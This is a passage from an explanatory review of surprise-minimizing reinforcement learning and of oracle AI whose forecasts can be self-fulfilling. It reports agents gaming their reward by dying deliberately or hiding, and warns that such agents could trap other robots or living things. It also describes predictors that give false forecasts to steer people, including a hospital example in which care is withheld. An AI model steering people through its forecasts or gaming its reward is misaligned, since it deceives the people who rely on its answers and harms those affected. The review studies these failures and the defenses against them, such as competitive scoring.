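|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 18.6 | 17.1 | 5.2 |
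| Assault | 193.1 | 181.8 | 124.9 |
| Berzerk | 197.2 | 180.0 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 264.4 | 269.1 | 274.9 |

In Tetris, the pieces keep falling, so acting at random produces almost as much entropy as seeking it. SMiRL can therefore lower the entropy a lot, but only by playing well. In Berzerk, it did barely better than random actions, and in River Raid it did slightly worse.

The researchers chose their main environments because these were unstable, and in all of them the predictable states are also the ones a good player wants. The results show that rewarding low surprise can produce skilled behavior, but not that it usually will.

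A reward for low surprise can also supplement another goal. In a simulation of energy demand, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the SMiRL reward, with a small weight, to an agent's usual reward. Energy use was steadier than with the usual reward alone.

### Losing on purpose and standing still

The agents also found ways to avoid surprise without playing well. In Doom, they learned to die as soon as possible, because a new game returned them to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training to prevent this. In Tetris, an agent could lose quickly by stacking every piece in one tower, which kept the rest of the board empty. The researchers changed the rules so that a loss cleared the board but did not end the episode or reset the agent's record of past states. The near-perfect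 play therefore depended on the researchers noticing and removing an easier solution.

When nothing in its world changes on its own, an agent can keep surprise low most easily by doing nothing. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same reward in two simple worlds. In one, butterflies moved at random, and the agent learned to catch them, which stopped them from moving. In the other, a maze where nothing else moved, the agent stood still.

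An agent rewarded for surprise instead found its way through the maze but avoided catching butterflies, because free ones were more surprising. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyzes a similar failure, in which an agent with this kind of reward keeps a random display running even though the display has nothing left to teach it.

Hugessen and colleagues combined the two rewards in an agent that chooses one of them at the start of each episode. It learns to favor whichever reward moves entropy further, up or down, from the level random actions would produce. This agent did well in both worlds, but it no longer consistently prefers predictable outcomes, because increases in entropy count as much as decreases.

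### Finding what is out of view

A SMiRL agent that sees only part of its world can avoid surprise by looking away. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a world with an empty room and a busy room where particles move around. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can stop any particle in view. When they applied the SMiRL reward to what the agent saw, the agent often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.

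Their alternative, IC2, gives the agent a model of the whole world, including the parts it can't currently see. The model produces a belief, a probability distribution over possible states of the world. If a particle moves out of view, the belief about its position spreads out, so hiding no longer removes the uncertainty.

There are several ways to turn beliefs into a reward. Suppose a particle spends equal time in each of four cells. The table shows the long-run penalty per step for three strategies.

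| Strategy | Uncertainty of the current belief | Surprise relative to the average belief | IC2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide, without knowing where the particle is | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Follow the particle around | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Stop the particle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent penalized only for its current uncertainty has no reason to stop the particle if it can follow the particle instead. The second penalty compares the agent's current belief with the average of all its beliefs so far, so it falls only if the particle stays in place. This penalty applies the SMiRL idea to beliefs and matches the aim of Rhinehart and colleagues.

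The IC2 penalty is the second column minus the first. Subtracting the current uncertainty encourages exploration, but in this idealized case an agent that stays ignorant forever also scores as well as one that gains control. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why an IC2 agent would look for particles.

In the experiments, IC2 agents found and stopped moving objects more reliably than SMiRL agents in the two-room world and in a 3D room with a bouncing box, and they shot more of the approaching monsters in a Doom scenario. Agents rewarded for gaining information found the objects and watched them, but generally didn't interfere. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the extra exploration explains why the IC2 agent in Doom kept turning to find new monsters. An agent with only the second penalty shot the monsters it could see, then kept facing the area it had just cleared.

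The IC2 agent can only control things its model represents. If the model had never encountered a moving particle, the agent would have no reason to look for one. The researchers therefore trained a separate agent to seek out situations the model predicted badly, and used that agent's experience to improve the model.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots rewarded this way might try to trap or disable one another, since each is a source of uncertainty for the others. An agent might trap or destroy living things around it for the same reason, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more. Rhinehart and colleagues didn't test either case.

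### Why don't animals stay in a dark room?

Neuroscientists have discussed a similar problem for much longer. According to Karl Friston's free-energy principle, organisms survive by keeping their surprise low. (A brain could calculate free energy, which is an upper limit on surprise.) But a dark, silent room offers hardly any surprises, and most animals don't look for one and stay there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on what an organism already expects. The entropy of the sensations, H(s), is low in a dark room, but organisms minimize H(s | m), their average surprise given their own model m, which can be high there.

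For example, suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1 percent and divides the rest equally among ten lively scenes. The surprise is 4.6 for each moment of darkness and 2.3 for each moment of a lively scene. The animal should therefore leave a dark room, even though the room never changes. Some animals do live in caves, and one whose model expects darkness should stay.

The reply works only if the expectations last. Suppose the first animal's expectations carry as much weight as 100 past observations, and it updates them by counting what it sees. After 100 moments in the dark, it gives darkness a probability of about 50 percent, and its surprise has fallen to 0.7. If it stays, its surprise approaches zero, whereas with ten equally common scenes it would remain at 2.3 per moment, so an animal that looked far enough ahead would stay in the dark and get used to it.

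Some expectations must therefore persist despite experience. Friston and colleagues count an organism's body and its evolved features as part of its model, and these don't change after an hour in the dark. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark add that some expectations about the body's internal state are innate and carry a lot of weight, while others gain weight through habit or social learning.

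### Where do the expectations come from?

Thornton, the information theorist, objects that this makes the principle too flexible. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium that all minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, the first robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper picture. The second does nothing because it finds blobs unsurprising. The third prefers checkered textures and ends up in a back room looking at a tartan flag. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant and flees. Almost any behavior minimizes surprise if we may choose the agent's probability model after seeing what it does.

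Friston answers that evolution selects the models with the lowest surprise in a given environment. The philosopher Clark accepts that a dark room wouldn't attract creatures like us, but notes that we then have to explain how we became such creatures. He doubts that every important feature of a mind reflects the minimization of surprise.

The objection seems right to me as far as predicting behavior goes.

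In another test, Berseth and colleagues filled a Tetris agent's record with pictures of a chosen board before the game began. The agent then arranged its blocks to resemble the picture, whether it showed a box or a checkerboard. An agent's initial expectations can work as goals, but the reward for low surprise doesn't determine what those goals are.

A theory can avoid this flexibility by specifying the expectations in advance. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews models in which animals learn behavior that keeps variables such as body temperature and sodium levels stable. Researchers can measure these variables without observing the animal's choices, so its behavior could contradict such a model. The model would also explain why a hungry animal leaves a dark room.

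Godfrey-Smith (2026) argues that action is for getting things done, not for serving prediction. In his view, acting sometimes makes an animal's sensations less surprising and sometimes doesn't.

### Looking further ahead

An agent may also leave a calm place because it expects a calmer future elsewhere. In one of Berseth and colleagues' environments, enemies chase the agent through a house, and it can reach a safe room only by finding doors whose positions change every game. Searching for the doors makes the early part of the game more surprising and the rest much less so. If searching adds 2 units of surprise per step for 10 steps, and the safe room then reduces surprise by 0.5 per step, the search lowers total surprise only if the agent can spend more than 40 steps in the room. SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to find the safe room, but it found the room when given an added bonus for visiting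 new places.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue similarly in *Curious Inferences* that minimizing prediction error over the long term favors curiosity in animals, because information gathered now reduces errors later. They think this motive arises only when an organism plans over an extended period.

Curiosity explains why an agent would leave a room to learn about the world, but not what it would do after learning everything. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, propose a reward that covers both stages:

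reward = information gain − λ × irreducible uncertainty.

Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about how the world works, and λ sets the penalty for randomness that it can't learn to predict. Let λ be 0.5, and suppose the agent can flip either a fair coin or a trick coin that always lands on the same side, but doesn't know which side. The agent learns nothing from flipping the fair coin, and the reward is −0.35. The first flip of the trick coin has a reward of 0.69, because the agent learns which side it always lands on. Later flips of the trick coin have a reward of zero, which is still better than the fair coin's.

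In a world that the agent has fully learned, nothing can score above zero. A dark room would be as good as any other activity without randomness, such as walking the same route every day, and better than anything involving chance. So this reward only postpones the dark-room problem. Furutanpey and Dustdar point out that Friston's reply doesn't apply here, because their agent has no preferences about what it observes. They mainly develop the theory, and test it only in the butterfly and maze worlds.

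Adding a goal gives the agent a reason to keep moving, but it may still avoid randomness on the way. In *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025), two agents had to cross a grid where some cells moved them unpredictably. The agent that accounted for uncertainty consistently took a longer route around those cells, while the agent with a simpler objective tried the shorter route through them. The first agent couldn't make the cells less random, so it reduced its uncertainty by avoiding them.

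## Would a powerful predictive AI make the world more predictable?

An agent rewarded for low surprise can dodge a fireball or stop a particle because it can act. Some researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems, called oracles, that only answer questions. An oracle makes forecasts but doesn't pursue goals on its own, so Oesterheld and colleagues think it could be safer than other powerful systems and still be useful. But an oracle can still affect the world because people act on its answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts this among the fundamental issues with oracles.

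The forecasts of a predictive AI, or oracle, influence events, and for some questions more than one forecast would come true if the oracle made it. Some of the resulting worlds are easier to predict than others, so a system that developers select for accuracy may come to make the forecasts that lead to the more predictable ones. Abram Demski dramatized this problem in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a prediction machine that might make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* illustrates the argument with a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market.

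*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) cites *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) for the worst case, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Whether a catastrophe would improve an oracle's score depends on details that hardly matter in ordinary forecasting. Suppose an oracle answers 1,000 questions a year with an average loss of 0.1. Its developers could train it to minimize its total loss, which is 100, or to maximize its total score, which is 900 if each answer scores 1 minus its loss. The two objectives are equivalent if the number of questions is fixed. But if the oracle's answers affect how many questions people ask, minimizing total loss favors fewer questions, while maximizing total score favors more.

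### Several forecasts can come true

Stuart Armstrong gives a deliberately odd example in *Predicting perverse donors*. A donor has written a charity a check for £1 million but, before handing it over, asks the charity to predict the amount. The donor then replaces the check with one for £1 less than the prediction, down to a minimum of £0, so the only correct prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a maximum of £2 million, the only correct prediction is £2 million. The original £1 million doesn't affect the correct prediction in either case.

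Armstrong doubts that many donors behave like this. He finds it more plausible that a forecast could have a large effect by giving someone a new idea of what to do. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year in profit asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI answers zero, the owner may conclude that the business is doomed and close it. If it answers $10 million, the owner may look for the one risky project that could earn that much and put everything into it. Either forecast could come true, though neither depends much on what the owner would have earned without asking.

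Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all correct. The table adds two incorrect forecasts.

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Expected squared loss |
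|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The correct forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same loss, although the bank probably survives after the first and fails after the second. Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest loss, and the announcement makes a run almost certain. Under log loss, a wrong forecast of 100 percent has infinite loss, so the best forecast is instead about 97 percent, which still leads to a 94 percent chance of a run.

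This outcome depends on the curve, which is invented. If the curve were mirrored, the best forecast would be 0 percent and the bank would almost certainly be safe. Squared loss favors whichever outcome the forecast can make more certain, whether or not that is a bank run.

Other proper scoring rules can favor a particular outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that a strictly proper rule that treats an event and its absence alike always gives a better score to the more extreme of two correct forecasts. But suppose the newspaper uses squared loss and adds one point to the forecaster's score whenever a run happens. If forecasts had no influence, the bonus wouldn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast would still score best on average. Here, the average score for a correct forecast p is p², so a correct forecast of 60 percent scores better than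 one of 10 percent, even though the outcome is much harder to predict.

### How inaccurate can the best forecast be?

In the biased coin example, the best forecast was 70 percent for an event with a true probability of 65 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues give a general limit on such errors. For a yes-or-no event under squared loss, the best forecast's error is at most the forecast's distance from 50 percent multiplied by how strongly forecasts influence the true probability. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the probability by a quarter of a point, the error can't exceed 12.5 points, because a forecast is never more than 50 points from 50 percent.

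A forecast can reach this limit. In one example with the same strength of influence, the only correct forecast is 83.3 percent, which has a loss of 0.139. A forecast of 100 percent raises the true probability to 87.5 percent and has a loss of 0.125, the lowest of any forecast. That forecast is 12.5 points above the true probability and almost 17 points above the correct forecast. Under log loss, the largest error at this strength of influence is about 5 points.

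*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the incentive with an analogy to betting. Suppose a trader owns many securities that pay $1 each if a certain candidate wins. If buying one more at too high a price makes a win slightly more likely, the purchase may be worth a small loss because it raises the value of all the others. Similarly, a forecaster who has given an event a high probability benefits if the event becomes more likely.

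For yes-or-no events, developers could in theory design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a rule has to penalize mistakes far more at some probabilities than at others. If forecasts have the quarter-strength influence above, keeping every error below one percentage point with their rule would make the penalty for the same small misreport about 8 times as large near 67 percent as near 50 percent. If the true probability can move as much as the forecast, the ratio is about 4,000. An AI trained on that rule might learn very little about events with an even chance.

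With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. The toy simulations mentioned earlier included 948 random cases with five outcomes under squared loss. Inaccuracy, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors for each outcome, averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases.

### Does the training reward influence?

These results describe the forecast with the lowest loss after people have reacted to it. An AI trained only on past data isn't rewarded for finding that forecast, because its predictions can't change that data. The same is true within each round of repeated retraining. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a system likely to be safer than one that minimizes its loss after deployment. If it settles on a forecast, that forecast is correct, and the system hasn't selected it over other correct forecasts for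 making the outcome easier to predict.

The AI can still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast that leads to a bad outcome. In the bank example, suppose the newspaper starts with a forecast of 50 percent and repeatedly replaces it with the observed frequency of runs. A run then happens 47.6 percent of the time, so the next forecast is lower, and the process ends at 10 percent. If the newspaper starts at 65 percent, the process ends at 90 percent. The different starting point alone makes a run nine times as likely, even though nobody rewarded the AI for causing runs.

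Reinforcement learning on later outcomes differs because the model makes varied forecasts, people react to them, and training then makes the forecasts with the best scores more common. In the bank example, a model that started near 90 percent would therefore move toward 100 percent, past the correct forecast. A model that started near 10 percent would move toward 3 percent and probably get stuck there, since every forecast in the middle has a higher loss.

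Hudson lists four ways a system could start choosing forecasts for their influence even if developers don't directly train it to. The model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to. Developers or markets might select among models by their accuracy after deployment, as in Krueger and colleagues' population-based training. A model trained on historical data might keep pursuing accuracy in a setting where it can influence the outcome. Finally, future developers might use training methods that don't rely on gradients.

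The second route seems to need the fewest assumptions about what happens inside the model. A buyer who compares two forecasting services by their track records will prefer the one whose forecasts came true, whatever the reason. King and Mertens similarly suggest in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a history of accuracy seems to be a reason to trust a predictor even when nobody can explain its success. If a good record also leads more people to act on the forecasts, the service's influence could grow with its reputation.

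The third route is more speculative, because it depends on what the model has learned to pursue. Armstrong thinks a system that has only made standard stock market predictions is unlikely to suddenly produce a highly manipulative one. He worries more about gradual learning. Ordinary forecasts already change people's behavior a little, so a system that keeps learning from the results could come to favor the most self-fulfilling ones and slowly get better at influencing people.

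### Can a predictor without goals be safe?

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. It would develop theories to explain its observations and use them to give probabilities as answers to questions, without goals of its own. If it only calculates what is probable given the evidence, nothing in that calculation favors an answer because it would make the world easier to predict.

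John Maxwell defends a similar view in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a reply to Demski's story. He compares a predictor to a stock analyst who is about to write that a company is overvalued. The analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, so the company would no longer be overvalued. To avoid embarrassment, the analyst looks for something to write that will still be true after publication. Maxwell argues that a machine learning system wouldn't take this extra step by default. The system would treat facts about itself like any other data, without recognizing that they were about itself.

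Hubinger disagreed in the comments. He argued that if the training data contain enough information about the predictor, it has to represent its own way of making predictions. Storing that representation separately from the machinery that makes the predictions would be wasteful, and training tends to favor simpler models, so he expects the two to merge. Maxwell replied that being good at predicting its own outputs wouldn't make a system aware of itself as an entity.

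Another commenter argued that a predictor could make self-fulfilling prophecies without recognizing itself. Suppose the predictor is a metal box on someone's desk. It doesn't know that it is the box, but it has noticed that the box always makes the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely her digital records are to survive for 100 years. The predictor works out that this depends on how carefully she protects them, which depends on the box's answer. A low probability would lead her to rely on paper, and so to buy paperclips. The predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest probability that would prove accurate once she heard it. It gives that as its own answer, which makes its belief about the box true.

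That story requires a strange belief at the start. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy describes a much simpler predictor that drifts toward one outcome even though it assumes that its predictions have no effect. It predicts outcome A or B, roughly in proportion to how often each has happened so far. When it predicts A, A happens 99 percent of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. B therefore happens slightly more often than it is predicted, so the predictor chooses B more and more often until it predicts only B.

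The result depends on B always following when the predictor names it. If B followed only 98 percent of the time, the predictor would settle at naming A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Someone who saw the outcomes but not the predictions would then have a squared loss of 0.22, close to the maximum. So a predictor that ignores its own influence doesn't always make the world more predictable.

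Demski's comments suggest how a person's reactions could add to the drift. Suppose someone often asks the machine what he will do, and tends to do what it predicts if he can see how to. His behavior becomes a little more regular. The machine learns the pattern, especially the predictions that work best as suggestions, and his behavior becomes more regular still. Demski argues that the machine and the person together carry out a kind of optimization, even though the learning algorithm isn't searching for self-fulfilling predictions.

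Removing goals from the predictor therefore removes one reason to expect steering, but it doesn't determine which forecast the predictor gives when several would be correct. A Scientist AI asked about the bank would face this problem too, because the evidence would support a forecast of 10 percent if the newspaper published 10 percent, and 90 percent if it published 90. The AI's designers would need a rule for choosing between the two forecasts, or would have to ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on what the newspaper publishes.

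### How many people would have to listen?

A forecast that few people act on has little influence, and the reward for exaggerating falls faster than the influence does. In the biased coin example with ε = 0.25, the best forecast had a loss 0.0022 lower than the correct one. If the forecasts had a tenth of the influence, the gain would be about 0.000007, less than a three-hundredth as much. Training might never detect a difference that small. However, influence may add up if a system makes many forecasts about connected events.

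Competition can weaken the incentive further. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when each trader in a prediction market has only a small effect on the price, the market's forecast ends up close to a correct one. Hardt and colleagues have a similar result for competing firms. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* suggests that if someone can build one oracle, others can probably build more. But several companies might offer the same underlying model, or models trained on much the same data. If their forecasts agreed, customers would react as they would to a single forecaster.

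People may also react in ways that make a forecast false. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted that Nineveh would be destroyed. The inhabitants repented and the city survived. Like the collision alarm described earlier, an oracle graded on accuracy would lose points for a successful warning, so it might score better by predicting something nobody would try to prevent.

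Armstrong argues that in practice, self-confirming forecasts are probably close to what would have happened anyway. Donors, for example, have limited money, and several people are usually involved in deciding how much to give. Forecasts can be truly self-fulfilling in politics, but he thinks this mostly happens when events could easily have gone either way. His exceptions are forecasts that lead people to try something new, like the company's $10 million profit. A more capable oracle would presumably find more of these forecasts, so experience with weak forecasters may be a poor guide to powerful ones.

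### Two forecasters in competition

Developers could try to remove the incentive to make outcomes easier to predict by scoring an oracle only when nobody reads its answer. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes this method, and *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) extends it to simpler predictors. Developers could also try making forecasters compete, as Hudson proposes.

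Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. Patients of a certain type have a 90 percent risk without the extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. No forecast is correct for them, because any forecast above 70 percent lowers their risk to 20 percent and any other forecast leaves it at 90 percent. The forecast with the lowest loss is exactly 70 percent. It has an expected squared loss of 0.13 and leaves the patients without the care that would save most of them. A forecast just above 70 percent would get them the care, but its expected loss would be 0.41.

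The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. An honest AI would put the risk at 20 percent with extra care and 90 percent without it. The hospital would give the care, and the expected loss on the tested forecast would be 0.16. But as in the earlier example of two projects, the AI can get a lower expected loss by giving a false forecast that nobody tests. If it claims that the risk with extra care is 95 percent, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected loss on the honest 90 percent forecast is 0.09.

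Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and scoring each on how much lower its loss is than the other's. If the hospital withholds care and the deaths become easier to predict, both losses fall by the same amount, so neither forecaster gains. Suppose both claim that the risk with extra care is 95 percent, and then one switches to the honest forecast of 20 percent. If the hospital goes by the more favorable forecast for each option, it now gives the care. The honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.16 and the other about 0.72, so the honest one scores better.

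Hudson proves that this works in general when there are two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium (where no forecaster can do better by changing its own forecasts), the decision-maker chooses the option it would have chosen if it had known those probabilities too. Each forecaster is honest about that option. It can't gain by misreporting the others, though it may not lose by it either. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competitive scoring can give the guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

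Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight options and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favored the options that looked best based on the forecasts. Training accounted for how each forecast would change the decision, so it directly rewarded models for steering.

With ordinary scoring, the models learned to influence the decision-maker toward options that were easier to predict, which made their forecasts for the chosen option very accurate. Their forecasts across all the options became less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, both accuracy across all the options and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

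In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. Hudson suspects that the small differences helped, because the more accurate forecaster gained when the decision-maker chose an option that the other had misjudged.

The experiment is a clear case of a trained predictor making false forecasts to get more predictable outcomes. But Hudson designed the training to reward influence, so the experiment doesn't show how often a predictor would learn to do this without such a reward.

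The theorem also assumes that the forecasters know the same things, and the incentive to steer can return if they don't. Suppose the hospital averages the two forecasts for each option, which Hudson shows is also safe when both forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose also that the second forecaster knows nothing and always answers 50 percent, so its squared loss is always 0.25. If the first forecaster is honest, the hospital gives the extra care, and the first forecaster's expected loss is 0.09 lower than the second's. If the first forecaster claims that every patient who gets the care will die, the average forecast for the chance of death is 75 percent with the care and 70 percent without it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the first forecaster's advantage grows to 0.16.
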